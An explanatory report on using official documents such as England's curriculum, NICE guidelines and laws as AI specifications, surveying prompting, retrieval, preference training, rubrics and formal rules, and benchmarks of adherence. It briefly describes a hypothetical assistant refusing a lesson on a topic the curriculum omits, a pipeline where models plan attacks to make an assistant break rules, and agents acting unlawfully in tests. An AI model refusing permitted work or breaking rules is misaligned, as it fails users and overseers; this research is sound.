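# Official documents as specifications for AI systems: curricula, clinical guidelines and legal codes

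## What does it mean to use an official document as an AI system's specification?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text that comes before. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to do this from very large collections of writing. Developers then train it further on conversations in which it plays the assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models.

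Alignment is the work of getting such a system to act as people want it to. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, split this work into a normative problem, which is to specify how an AI system should act, and a technical problem, which is to make the system comply. A specification answers the normative problem. It is the statement of how an AI system should behave, against which people train, prompt or judge the system. (To prompt a model is to put instructions into the text that it continues.)

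Developers usually write the specification themselves. A model spec is a developer's written account of how its models should behave; Anthropic, the company behind Claude, calls its version a constitution. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first. Most of them are prohibitions, and neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override them. Below these come OpenAI's own adjustable rules, then the businesses' instructions, then the user's, and last a layer of defaults on matters such as style, which even a hint from the user can override. (OpenAI calls these defaults "guidelines", but they are unrelated to clinical guidelines.) OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the text as a target, usually up to three months ahead of the models' current behaviour. When the text and the behaviour differ, OpenAI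 can change either one.

An official document is a curriculum, clinical guideline or legal text that a body other than the AI developer, such as a ministry, medical society, agency or legislature, issues for human practitioners. A developer that adopts one as its system's specification gives up some control over it, because the issuing body decides when the text changes. Official documents appeal partly because they have legitimacy, since laws, at least ideally, come from public and accountable procedures, unlike company policies.

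Schools in England already have a working example in Aila, an assistant that helps teachers plan lessons. Oak National Academy, a public body that publishes free lessons, runs it. According to Oak National Academy's *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, a government transparency record from December 2024, the teacher enters a subject, a school stage or a title, and the software searches a store drawn from Oak's roughly 10,000 lessons for similar ones. If the teacher picks one as a basis, the software adds it to the prompt for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which drafts the new lesson section by section while the teacher accepts or edits each part. Fetching stored passages in response to a question and giving them to the model is called retrieval. In this design, the national curriculum reaches the model indirectly, through lessons that human writers had already aligned with it. Clark (2025) reported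 in *Your top 5 questions about Aila, our AI lesson assistant, answered* that over 30,000 teachers used Aila in its first six months.

### How binding laws, curricula and guidelines are

Laws bind the people they apply to, whether or not those people agree. Legislatures enact and amend statutes, and courts settle what they mean. A binding law can still leave most details open. Section 78 of the Education Act 2002, for example, requires every maintained school in England (a state school under a local authority) to offer a balanced and broadly based curriculum that promotes pupils' "spiritual, moral, cultural, mental and physical development", but it doesn't specify how many hours of music to teach. Courts can also change the law without a new statute, as the UK Supreme Court did in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) when it changed what doctors must tell patients about the risks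 of treatment.

A statute can make a curriculum binding. The law requires England's education secretary to publish a programme of study for each subject, setting out what pupils should learn at each key stage (a block of two to four school years). Maintained schools must teach these programmes. The government describes the status of the *National curriculum in England* (2013) slightly less strictly: "you must follow it unless there's a good reason not to". Under the framework, academies, which are state schools outside local-authority control, have a looser duty to offer a balanced and broadly based curriculum.

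The *National curriculum in England* sets a minimum. It describes itself as an outline of core knowledge and as "just one element in the education of every child". Schools may add other subjects and topics, so a lesson on something absent from the document does not breach it. There is time in the school day to "range beyond" the specifications, and teachers need not cover the examples in square brackets.

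The Department for Education rarely revises England's whole school curriculum. According to the House of Commons Library's *The school curriculum in England* (2025), the last review before the present one took place in the early 2010s. The government announced the present review in July 2024, the reviewers reported in November 2025, and the department opened a public consultation on a draft, *Education for all* (2026), on 30 November 2026.

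Clinical guidelines give advice as a set of recommendations, each setting out what to do for particular patients and how strong the recommendation is. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) draws 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines, issued by health departments, hospitals and medical societies in nine countries and regions and by two international organisations. In England the main issuer is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Its committees weigh published studies, expert testimony and the views of patients and practitioners, and under the NICE manual they are to use their judgement about what the evidence means. NICE shows the strength of a recommendation through its wording, using "offer" where there is clear and strong evidence of benefit and "consider" where the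 benefit is less certain.

NICE explicitly leaves much to the clinician. Its guideline on ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome) opens with a statement, available in the ME Association's *Professional Responsibility*, that professionals should take the guideline fully into account alongside the patient's needs and preferences. The statement adds that it is "not mandatory to apply the recommendations" and that the guideline does not override the duty to decide what suits the individual. After a newspaper reported that doctors "must" send obese patients to cookery classes, Mark Baker, then NICE's director of guidelines, wrote in *Guidelines, not tramlines* (2017) that NICE recommendations never instruct a doctor to do anything.

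Calling NICE guidelines advisory may understate their weight in practice. Expert witnesses often refer to them when a court has to decide whether a practitioner fell short, according to *NICE guidelines*, an article by the law firm Hill Dickinson. The firm also points to *R (Rose) v Thanet CCG*, in which a local NHS funding body had considered the guidelines but declined to apply them because it disagreed. The firm concludes that a practitioner who merely considered the guidance is unlikely to escape liability for not applying it. The case concerned a public body's funding policy, so the firm is inferring that the same reasoning extends to an individual doctor's negligence. Still, a clinician needs a reason for departing from a guideline, even an advisory one.

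### From a practitioner's text to a machine's target

These documents were written for a trained reader, and much of their content depends on having one. A doctor who departs from a guideline has usually examined the patient, whereas a model has only what is in the conversation. OpenAI concedes that its assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation". It is easy to copy into a prompt an instruction to consider individual circumstances, but the prompt often doesn't include those circumstances.

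Turning a document into a target also tends to change the level of detail at which it applies. *COGENT* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) breaks a set of American school science standards into 29 science concepts, 79 core ideas and a list of learning outcomes for each grade from 1 to 5. A model receives one combination of these and writes a short reading passage for it, about 300 words in grade 3. A second model then scores the passage from 1 to 5 for how well it fits the standard. This is a sensible way to get usable reading material, but it turns standards meant to organise years of teaching into a test of every passage, and a digression that a good teacher might allow would presumably lower the score. Similarly, when a developer scores answers only as matching or not matching a guideline, the difference between "offer" and "consider" is lost.

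An AI system also cannot take on the responsibility that an official document may assign to its human reader, because it is not a legal person. When NICE recommends a medicine for a use outside its licence, for example, it expects the prescriber to take full responsibility for the decision. For laws, Kolt and colleagues suggest getting around this problem by designing the system to obey the rules that would apply to a human actor, whether or not they apply to the system. They find some support in two recent statutes, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both refer to conduct by an AI model that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. This support is rather thin, because the passage describes a category of risk and the duties in both acts fall on developers.

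Giving a model the text of an official document does not make the document binding on the model. In OpenAI's ranking of instructions, quoted passages and tool outputs have no authority by default, and the model should disregard any instructions in them unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them authority. A retrieved clinical guideline is therefore only information until the developer tells the model to follow it. The developer could also turn every "consider" in the guideline into a fixed rule. How binding the document is for the model is a design decision, and it may differ from how binding the document is for a doctor or a teacher.

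Some issuing bodies have begun to write with software in mind. In *New curriculum to give young people the skills for life and work*, the government promised that England's next curriculum would be machine-readable for the first time, so that teachers can sequence their courses more easily. The Department for Education put a prototype, *The draft national curriculum in England* (2026), online with the consultation. Oak has separately converted the national curriculum into a knowledge graph, a store of subjects, topics and the relations between them, which it describes as structured data "rather than text that software has to interpret". Downes (2026), in *Making the national curriculum machine-readable*, quotes this phrase with interest but wonders whether a curriculum is better thought of as a heuristic, something to try out and adjust, than as an algorithm. The text still has to be interpreted,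 but the people who build the graph do this once, on behalf of every developer who uses it.

### Gaps, conflicts and lags

Some notation helps distinguish the possible failures. Let s be a situation and let D(s) be the set of actions that a document supports in s. For a law that only prohibits, D(s) contains every action the law does not prohibit. This notation is only shorthand, because ministries do not publish D(s), a set does not distinguish strong recommendations from weak ones, and two careful readers may derive different sets from the same sentence.

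There is a gap if D(s) is empty or omits an action that competent practitioners rightly take. Suppose a teacher asks Aila for a lesson on beekeeping, which the curriculum doesn't cover. Clark explains that for topics outside the national curriculum, Aila draws on what the underlying language model can supply. Its prompt includes Oak National Academy's guidance on lesson design, originally meant for the partners who wrote Oak's lessons, and examples of what to do and what to avoid. The developer has therefore covered the gap with a document of its own. An assistant would be wrong to refuse the request because the curriculum omits beekeeping, since the curriculum sets a minimum for what is taught and doesn't rule out other topics.

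Two documents conflict in s if each supports something but they support nothing in common, so that D₁(s) ∩ D₂(s) is empty. For example, a developer might tell a prescribing assistant both to follow NICE guidelines and to suggest only licensed uses of medicines. If the only medicine NICE supports for a patient is recommended outside the terms of its licence, no suggestion satisfies both instructions. Human prescribers can still follow NICE because the licence does not forbid them from prescribing the medicine for that use. NICE flags that the use is outside the licence, and the prescriber follows professional guidance and takes responsibility for the choice. The conflict becomes impossible to resolve only when someone requires both documents to be followed without exception.

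Lag is the delay between a change in evidence or circumstances and the revision of the document, and then between that revision and a change in the model's behaviour. In the notation, the D(s) of the version in use differs from what the current version, or current evidence, supports. England's current curriculum, for example, dates from 2013 and was last updated in December 2014. The Department for Education intends to publish a new one in summer 2027, for first teaching in September 2028. A lesson assistant that still stores only the old lessons in autumn 2028 will plan for a superseded curriculum. A model that treats the November 2026 draft as already in force makes the opposite mistake, because schools have to teach the old text until September 2028.

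A model can also fail by not following a document that is sound and up to date. In their guideline study, Tan and colleagues tested whether models could identify a recommendation present in a conversation and, separately, whether the models' own replies followed it. GPT-5 and a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, each identified about 79% of the recommendations. But adherence, meaning how often a model's output matched the guideline for the case at hand, was 63% for GPT-5 and 22% for Llama 3 8B. Both faced the same 32,155 recommendations, so flaws in the guidelines cannot account for the difference. Better training might close that difference, but a model with perfect adherence would still reproduce every gap in the guidelines, and training toward them would not help patients they leave out.

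## How is a document turned into a target for a model?

Models pick up fragments of published guidelines and curricula from their training text, but a developer who wants a model to follow a particular document has to do more than rely on that. There are several ways to do it. Developers often combine them, and all of them lose something, usually the qualifications first. An invented sentence, in a form that clinical guidelines commonly take, makes the losses easier to see:

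> Consider drug A for adults whose back pain has lasted more than 12 weeks despite exercise, unless they have kidney disease, and discuss the risks with them first.

Suppose also that another chapter of the guideline defines exercise as a supervised programme of at least six weeks.

### Putting the text in the prompt

The most direct way is to paste the document into the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. The model needs no retraining, so when the issuing body revises the document, the developer can swap in the new version the same day. If the whole guideline fits, the model receives the full sentence about drug A and the definition of exercise. However, it may not give each word due weight, particularly when the document runs to hundreds of pages.

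Some systems include far less than the full document. *Scaling Laws for Educational AI Agents* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes EduClaw, a platform with more than 330 teaching assistants for school subjects. A user types one sentence, such as "high school mathematics tutoring assistant", and a language model expands it into a profile with sections on the assistant's role, teaching priorities, standards and answer format. The standards section lists reference frameworks, for example the national mathematics curriculum. Software then builds a working assistant from the profile. The whole process takes less than a minute.

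The steps that Wu and colleagues describe do not include giving the assistant the text of the curriculum. The assistant gets only the curriculum's name and whatever the underlying model has learned about it. The medical equivalent would be an instruction to follow the back pain guideline, without its text. A model might well recall drug A but miss the exception for kidney disease, and the developer could not tell which edition it was recalling.

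### Retrieving passages

Retrieval suits documents that are too long for a prompt. The software often finds the closest passages by converting the question and the stored text into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The model then answers from a handful of extracts.

*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval as a baseline for a more elaborate system. The tests used HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own grading criteria. On 1,000 especially hard conversations, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 37.6% by itself, 40.4% with more reasoning, and 45.7% with five retrieved passages. On a separate set of 525 tasks from clinicians' chats, retrieval raised the score from 41.2% to 69.9%.

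These gains probably overstate the benefit of retrieval. Fan and colleagues extracted the passages from HealthBench's own grading criteria, not from published guidelines, so the passages resemble what the graders reward. The team reports leaving the test conversations out of the store, but a later part of the paper separates guidance written for the conversation at hand from guidance written for other conversations, which is hard to reconcile with a complete exclusion.

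With retrieval, the sentence about drug A reaches the model word for word. But the definition of exercise is in a different passage, which a question about back pain may not retrieve. A patient who went jogging twice and gave up would then seem to qualify for the drug. General statements at the front of the guideline, such as NICE's reminder that its recommendations are not mandatory, may also not be retrieved.

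### Generating training examples from the document

Training changes the model itself, so the text no longer has to be in the prompt. But training requires examples, and writing them from a rulebook by hand is slow. *Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. It uses OpenAI's Model Spec, a developer's document, but the method could start from any text that someone can break into rules.

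The pipeline first labels each rule by whether it encourages or forbids something, the stage of the interaction it governs, its topic and the family of similar rules it belongs to. It then draws subsets of 8 to 13 rules and treats each subset as a small specification. To settle conflicts, it ranks the rules within each subset, starting with those about earlier stages. Within a stage, prohibitions outrank encouragements, and remaining ties go to rules with exceptions and then to the more detailed rule.

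Next, several language models produce the examples. One plans how to get an assistant to break a rule, another writes the request, and a third answers it. A judge model checks the answer, and the pipeline keeps it as the rejected example if it breaks the specification within five turns. The model being trained is then given the rules and answers the same request, and this answer becomes the preferred example. The attacking and defending models swap roles and continue. Finally, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to make the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones.

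Wang and colleagues did this for ten small specifications, with between 277 and 720 pairs of answers for each, at about four cents a pair. GPT-4o-mini scored compliance from 0 to 1. The average score rose for all three small open models tested, from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.89 to 0.93 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.83 to 0.92 for GPT-oss-20B. The models also refused harmless requests less often in most of the tests, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from general caution.

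The pipeline ranks the rules itself, without using the levels of authority that OpenAI's document assigns to its instructions. A rule that depends on another loses that connection when the two are in different subsets. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the subsets only approximate the full document, and that gaps or inconsistencies in the source will limit any model they train on it.

The method would probably teach the kidney disease exception in the sentence about drug A well, because violations are easy to provoke and recognise. The word "consider" is harder to teach, because an answer complies whether it recommends the drug or weighs it and decides against it. Neither answer can serve as the rejected example, so the pairs would contain little information about how strong the recommendation is.

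### Critiquing answers and reasoning over the text

In the early 2020s, developers mostly relied on people to compare answers. Anthropic's May 2023 post, partially copied on Longterm Wiki, describes how contractors saw two responses from a model and chose the better one by a principle such as helpfulness. This was slow and exposed the contractors to disturbing material.

Constitutional AI, introduced by Anthropic in 2022, gave a model much of the work that contractors had done. The model critiques its own responses against written principles and revises them (Fortune, 2026). A model also compares pairs of responses and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices replace the contractors' choices in training. The process uses a short list of principles and a large number of requests to produce a model that tends to follow the principles. However, because every comparison produces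 a winner, the better of two bad responses still counts as the preferred one.

Anthropic took some of its principles for Claude from an official document, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Its *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reprints the 58 principles that the company had written for Claude, and the first eight carry numbers that match articles 1 to 27 of the declaration. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told VentureBeat that the company chose such principles because they "enjoy broad agreement and were created in a participatory way". It added others inspired by companies' terms of service.

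The rewriting changed the Declaration's form and left out some of its content. Article 1, as the United Nations adopted it in 1948, begins, "All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights." In Claude's constitution this became an instruction to prefer whichever response "most supports and encourages freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", which turned a statement of what people are entitled to into a way of ranking two responses. A single principle covers articles 11 to 17, but it doesn't mention the rights to seek asylum and to have a nationality, which those articles include. No principle covers articles 28 to 30, even though article 29 contains the Declaration's main qualification, that the rights can be limited only by law and only where this is necessary for purposes such as protecting other people's rights (Amnesty International, 2021).

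In January 2026, Anthropic replaced this list with *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which generally favors good judgment over strict rules because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. The constitution does not incorporate the Declaration. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, note that it never uses the term "human rights", although it lists overlapping values such as privacy, education and political freedom. They regret the omission because human rights law could have given the constitution an internationally legitimate basis and a common language across countries.

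Anthropic has also changed the training. Claude now uses the constitution to produce many kinds of training data, including material that helps it learn the document, conversations to which the document is relevant, suitable responses and rankings of responses. This makes constitutional AI more like SpecAlign in how it generates examples, though it works from a text that consists largely of explanations and reasons.

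OpenAI took a related approach with deliberative alignment, which it published in December 2024. A model first answers requests with the relevant policy text in its prompt and writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies. A judge model discards the poor attempts. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy and reason about it without seeing the text. Then, during reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the policy scores the model's new answers.

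This approach suits a word like "consider" better than a plain comparison of answers does, because the model can work out whether drug A makes sense for the patient. However, the model works from memory, so if the issuing body revises the guideline, the model may keep reasoning from the old version until someone retrains it. A developer can reduce this problem by letting the system look up the text. Kolt and colleagues mention systems that both retrieve specifications and deliberate over them before answering.

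### Distilling expertise into scoring rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an answer. In reinforcement learning with rubrics, the model writes several answers to a question, a judge model scores each against the list, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built rubrics starting from 7,034 medical questions from public collections, each with two competing answers. Three physicians judged which answer in each pair was better. All three agreed only 55% of the time, so the majority decided. GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric that reflected the choice, and physicians corrected it until two of them accepted it. The work took 111 physicians about 632 hours and cost roughly $15,000.

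That is too expensive to repeat for every new question, so the team grouped recurring criteria into 119 principles, sorted by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. Under one principle, the model should state its limits and avoid a definitive diagnosis when only a physical examination or a test could settle the case. For each of 16,872 further questions, GPT-5.1 classified the situation, looked up the matching principles and turned them into 7 to 20 criteria.

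After training on both sets of questions, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 33.4% on HealthBench-Hard, up from 15.0%. OpenAI's larger o3 scored 31.6%, and the medical model Baichuan-M2 scored 34.7%. The gain on a separate test of medical reasoning was much smaller, from 54.9% to 59.8%. The scoring is also a weak point, because the model Lyu and colleagues used as a judge disagreed with their reference judge on about one criterion in eight.

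This pipeline uses no guideline text. The 119 principles record what physicians preferred and wrote down, so they reflect medical societies' recommendations only indirectly. This may help in some cases, since a physician who knows when to depart from a guideline can include that knowledge in a rubric. But a physician may also misremember the guideline and write the error into the rubric, and there is no way to trace a criterion from the finished model back to a published recommendation.

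A developer could use the same method with criteria taken from a guideline. The prompts that Lyu and colleagues published require positively worded items that a judge can verify directly from the answer. For the invented sentence, these might be "suggests drug A for back pain lasting more than 12 weeks", "asks about kidney disease" and "mentions the risks". The first item omits the word "consider", so an answer that weighs the drug and reasonably decides against it earns no more on that item than an answer that overlooks it. The last item requires only a mention of the risks, not a discussion, so one stock sentence satisfies it. The rubric keeps the exception for kidney disease only because its writer gave the exception its own item.

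### Translating recommendations into formal rules

A formal rule keeps conditions and exceptions explicit. VerClin, the system for which Fan and colleagues used retrieval as a baseline, has a language model translate each piece of guidance into triggers, exclusions and a priority. A condition *c* takes the form

*c* = ⋁ᵢ ⋀ⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ

where each *p* is a statement about the patient. The condition holds if, for at least one of the lists *i*, every statement in the list is true. Another step turns the conversation into separate claims, each with its subject, its timing and the words that support it.

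An ordinary program then compares the two, so this step gives the same result every time. It assigns each statement one of four values: entailed by the evidence, contradicted by it, both, or unknown. The "unknown" value matters in medicine because a conversation leaves most things unsaid, and a patient who hasn't mentioned kidney disease may still have it.

For the invented sentence, the trigger would require the patient to be an adult who has had back pain for more than 12 weeks and has already tried exercise. Kidney disease would be an exclusion. If the conversation establishes that the patient has it, the exclusion correctly overrides the trigger and the recommendation is dropped. But under VerClin's logic, an unknown exclusion does not cancel a proved trigger, so the recommendation still counts as a match if nobody has mentioned the patient's kidneys. A careful doctor would ask first.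 The model that writes the final answer might also ask, but the rule doesn't require it to.

The rule does not record the word "consider". VerClin grades triggers as strong, moderate or weak, but the grade describes how well the case matches the guidance, not how firmly the guideline recommends the treatment. The priority records how risky it would be to leave the guidance out. Fan and colleagues compensate by also passing the original sentences to the model that writes the answer, so "consider" reaches that model as text, with the same uncertain influence it would have in any prompt.

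Several steps lie between the match and the answer. A language model gives its judgment on unknown statements that could still change the result, and the program recalculates. Models in the role of medical specialists then discard guidance that doesn't suit the case. The system sorts what remains by

*d* = 1 + *ρ* + *σ*

where *ρ* runs from 0 for critical priority to 3 for low, *σ* runs from 0 for a strong trigger to 2 for a weak one, and lower totals come first. Critical guidance with a weak trigger gets 3 and low-priority guidance with a strong trigger gets 4, so a dangerous possibility can come ahead of a likelier but less serious one. GPT-5.2 then writes the answer under an instruction to include the accepted guidance. Nothing checks whether it did. The formal rules control what guidance the model receives, and they don't verify the reasoning or the advice that follows.

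VerClin scored 50.4% on the hard HealthBench conversations, against 45.7% for retrieval, and 74.4% against 69.9% on the clinicians' tasks. On 211 cases from a third benchmark, LLMEval-Med, the two tied at 90.5%. Removing the language model's judgments on unknown statements lowered the score on the clinicians' tasks by 8.7 points, while removing the part that represents clinical concepts in a fixed vocabulary raised it by half a point. Much of the benefit therefore depends on a language model's judgment where the logic gives no answer.

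Fan and colleagues also corrected the system's rules using its failures on the same benchmarks, and they describe the results as fitted to those benchmarks. They ran each system only once and did not measure how often the translation into logic was wrong.

### A curriculum as the target

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built ConnectED, a lesson-planning system for Vietnamese schools that combines prompting with training. They based it on Official Dispatch 5512, an instruction that Vietnam's education ministry issued in December 2020. The dispatch requires teachers to set objectives for knowledge, competencies and qualities, and to organise classroom activities in four steps. ConnectED puts these requirements into prompt templates, and a teacher approves or changes the result at each stage of planning.

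The team also trained the underlying model, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. The training material included official textbooks, national examination materials, about 700 Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and examples of how to turn away unsafe requests from pupils. In supervised fine-tuning the model learned to imitate good answers. For preference optimisation, the team sampled competing answers from several models and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro rank them. They write the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

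L = −E[log σ(β(log π(*y*⁺|*x*) − log π(*y*⁻|*x*)))]

*x* is a question, *y*⁺ is the preferred answer, *y*⁻ is the rejected one, and π is the probability the model gives an answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to the gap between the two answers. The standard form of DPO also measures this gap relative to the model before training. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. A second term keeps the model close to the supervised examples.

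The formula has no term for a curriculum, so a curriculum can affect it only through the choice of *y*⁺. Gemini ranked the answers by correctness, clarity, teaching tone and suitability for pupils. The listed criteria did not include agreement with the dispatch.

The trained model correctly answered 87.02% of 3,119 questions from Vietnam's 2025 national high school examination, up from 80.92% before training. Without preference optimisation it reached 85.91%, so most of the gain came from the supervised examples.

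The examination score probably reflects mainly general knowledge of the subjects. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.54% on the same questions without the team's training, and it would be odd for a general-purpose model to beat one trained on Vietnamese textbooks if the score measured fidelity to the Vietnamese curriculum. The score is still some evidence of fidelity, because the examination covers subjects that the schools teach, and a model that gets the chemistry wrong will write bad chemistry lessons however well it follows the dispatch. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out an overlap between the training material and the test questions.

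The ratings from 18 teachers are somewhat more relevant to compliance. Average satisfaction was 4.7 out of 5 for the full system and 3.8 without the component that checks plans against the curriculum. This suggests that teachers value the check, but it doesn't show whether the plans comply. A more direct test would ask teachers to mark lesson plans against each requirement in the dispatch, without knowing which system had written them. They could then catch a plan that is factually correct but teaches material from a later school year, which examination scores would not reveal.

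## How closely do models follow the documents?

Researchers have measured in some detail how closely models follow clinical guidelines and a few areas of law, but only roughly how closely they follow curricula. The models they tested date from April 2024 to the first half of 2026, and developers have since released successors to most of them. The scores are therefore a better guide to where models go wrong than to how often the latest ones do.

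### Clinical guidelines

The guideline study by Tan and colleagues used a test called CPGBench. For each of its 32,155 recommendations, the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation in which a simulated clinician applies the recommendation to a simulated patient. To test detection, the team showed a model the whole conversation and asked it to list any clinical recommendations and the guidelines they came from. To test adherence, they cut the conversation off just before the clinician applies the recommendation and had the model write the next reply. They did not give the model the guideline or tell it to follow one. GPT-4o then scored the reply 1 if it contained the recommendation and 0 if it did not.

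The eight models, released between April 2024 and August 2025, detected 71.1% to 89.6% of the recommendations, adhered to 21.8% to 63.2%, and named the right guideline for only 3.6% to 29.7%. The team picked out 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could cause severe harm within hours or days. Every model detected a larger share of these than of the full set but adhered to a smaller share. GPT-5's adherence was about two percentage points lower, and Llama 3 8B's was about five points lower.

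Tan and colleagues interpret the difference between detection and adherence as a gap between knowing the guidelines and applying them, but this may overstate what the models know. The detection test includes the recommendation in the conversation, so a model can find it by reading carefully, even if it has never seen the guideline. DeepSeek-R1, which detected the most recommendations, had also written the conversations.

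Fifty-six clinicians licensed in China checked 1,500 of the conversations and found nearly all of them suitable for the test. However, they gave more than half only partial marks for clinical soundness, for example because the simulated clinician had said too little about a treatment's risks. Clinicians and postgraduate medical students also rescored a sample of the models' replies as 0, 0.5 or 1. Where they gave a 0 or 1, they mostly agreed with GPT-4o, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

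But this figure leaves out the replies that the human raters scored 0.5, which made up about 44% of the sample. GPT-4o could only pass or fail these, and it passed 43% of them. By these proportions, the raters considered about a third of the replies GPT-4o passed to be only partial matches. One recommendation was to use the immunotherapy tebentafusp for a cancer of the eye. GPT-4o, which was both the judge and one of the tested models, wrote that newer therapies "like immunotherapy" might be an option, and it passed this reply when judging.

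A model can also match a guideline without having learned it. A guideline on gambling suggests brief motivational interviewing for people who are reluctant to seek help. GPT-4o did something like this, although the guideline came out after the model. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model's generally encouraging manner may have been enough to produce the match.

Unlike the evidence above, *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do when given the guideline, and it uses newer models. The team started with 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines published between 2020 and 2025. GPT-5.2 turned each one into a decision tree, in which every fork is a question about the patient and every endpoint is a decision. It then wrote a patient description for each route through a tree, which produced 42,353 cases.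 The team ran 16 models on 7,458 of them, with the relevant guideline in the prompt each time.

When the models received the full patient description, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the guideline's decision in 75.4% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 65.1% and GPT-5.4 in 63.1%. Qwen3-235B, an older model that anyone can download, scored 75.8%. Every model got about a quarter or more of the decisions wrong, so supplying the guideline is not enough to ensure that models follow it. The task differs from the one in CPGBench, so comparing the two sets of percentages can't show how much supplying the guideline helps.

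In a harder version, the models had to gather the information by asking the patient one question at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to 45.4% and GPT-5.4 to 23.7%. Some of GPT-5.4's drop has little to do with medicine, because it completed only 75% of the conversations in the required format, compared with 99% for Claude. Claude's 30-point drop is still a concern, because patients rarely arrive with a complete written summary.

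Chen and colleagues also compared the steps that led to each decision. A judge model rated how well each of the model's steps matched a step in the guideline, from 0 to 1. A program then found the best way to pair up the two sequences while keeping both in order, and averaged the mismatches:

cost = (1/*K*) Σₖ (1 − *c*ₖ)

Here *K* is the number of pairs and *c*ₖ is the rating of pair *k*, so a cost of 0 means that the model followed the guideline's steps exactly. GPT-5.4 had the lowest cost, 28.4%. Claude's cost was 32.4%, although its decisions were more accurate than GPT-5.4's. Two human raters compared 200 pairs of pathways, and their preferences agreed with this measure 90% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other.

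Steps are worth checking as well as decisions. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Goodhart's Law* that a check of the final output cannot reveal that an agent skipped a required step, such as verifying consent. A model might, for example, recommend the right drug by luck, without asking about kidney disease. But comparing steps also penalizes a model for taking harmless steps in a different order, as many doctors do.

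Training on medical material didn't reliably help. Baichuan-M3, a medical model built on Qwen3-235B, got 66.7% of the decisions right when given full descriptions, nine points below Qwen3-235B. When the models had to ask questions, Baichuan-M3 did better, at 35.1% against 26.6%.

Both of these studies used invented patients, but *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 121 real lung cancer patients. Thirteen oncologists traced the patients' paths through the decision tree in a guideline from the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network, and eight model configurations then attempted the same task. The best two, GPT-5 on its medium reasoning setting and o3, chose the same treatment as the oncologist for 36.4% of patients. This is a poor result, but when two oncologists worked on the same patients, they matched on only 64% of treatments. That figure is very uncertain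 because it comes from just 11 patients, but it suggests that no model could score near 100% on this test.

The annotation took about 47 minutes a patient, and the oncologists cost $500 an hour, so Unell and colleagues looked for a way to estimate adherence without experts. They asked each model the same question several times and recorded how often its answers agreed. When they counted consistent answers as right and inconsistent ones as wrong, the scores were typically within about 8 percentage points of those based on the oncologists' labels.

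They also trained a small classifier to predict whether a particular answer was correct, using the model's agreement with itself and with other models. Training it requires some expert labels. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the classifier would rate the correct one as more trustworthy about 80% of the time on average. Llama 3.3 70B raises that average because it was wrong so often that its errors were easy to predict. For DeepSeek-R1, without the comparison with other models, the figure was 58%, not much better than chance. Checking consistency also doesn't catch errors when a model has learned the wrong version of a guideline and repeats it every time.

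### Laws and terms of use

Legal tests mostly use agents, which are models that use software tools to do things like search files or fetch web pages. Researchers can then check what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 60 ordinary workplace requests, expanded to 600 with generated variants. An agent could carry out each request lawfully or unlawfully, in areas such as data protection, copyright and discrimination. A program compared the values that the agent entered into its tools with a list of unlawful values, each backed by a citation to EU law. Seven models from around 2025 acted lawfully in between 38.1% (Qwen3 14B) and 55.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of runs. The margin of error is about nine points either way, so much of the ranking could be due to chance. The scores also exclude runs in which the agent never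 used the necessary tool, which left only about 30% of runs in one category. If some agents held back because the request looked unlawful, the scores give them no credit for it.

Lichkovski and colleagues added the relevant legal articles to a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent's instructions and told it to comply, but this made a negligible difference.

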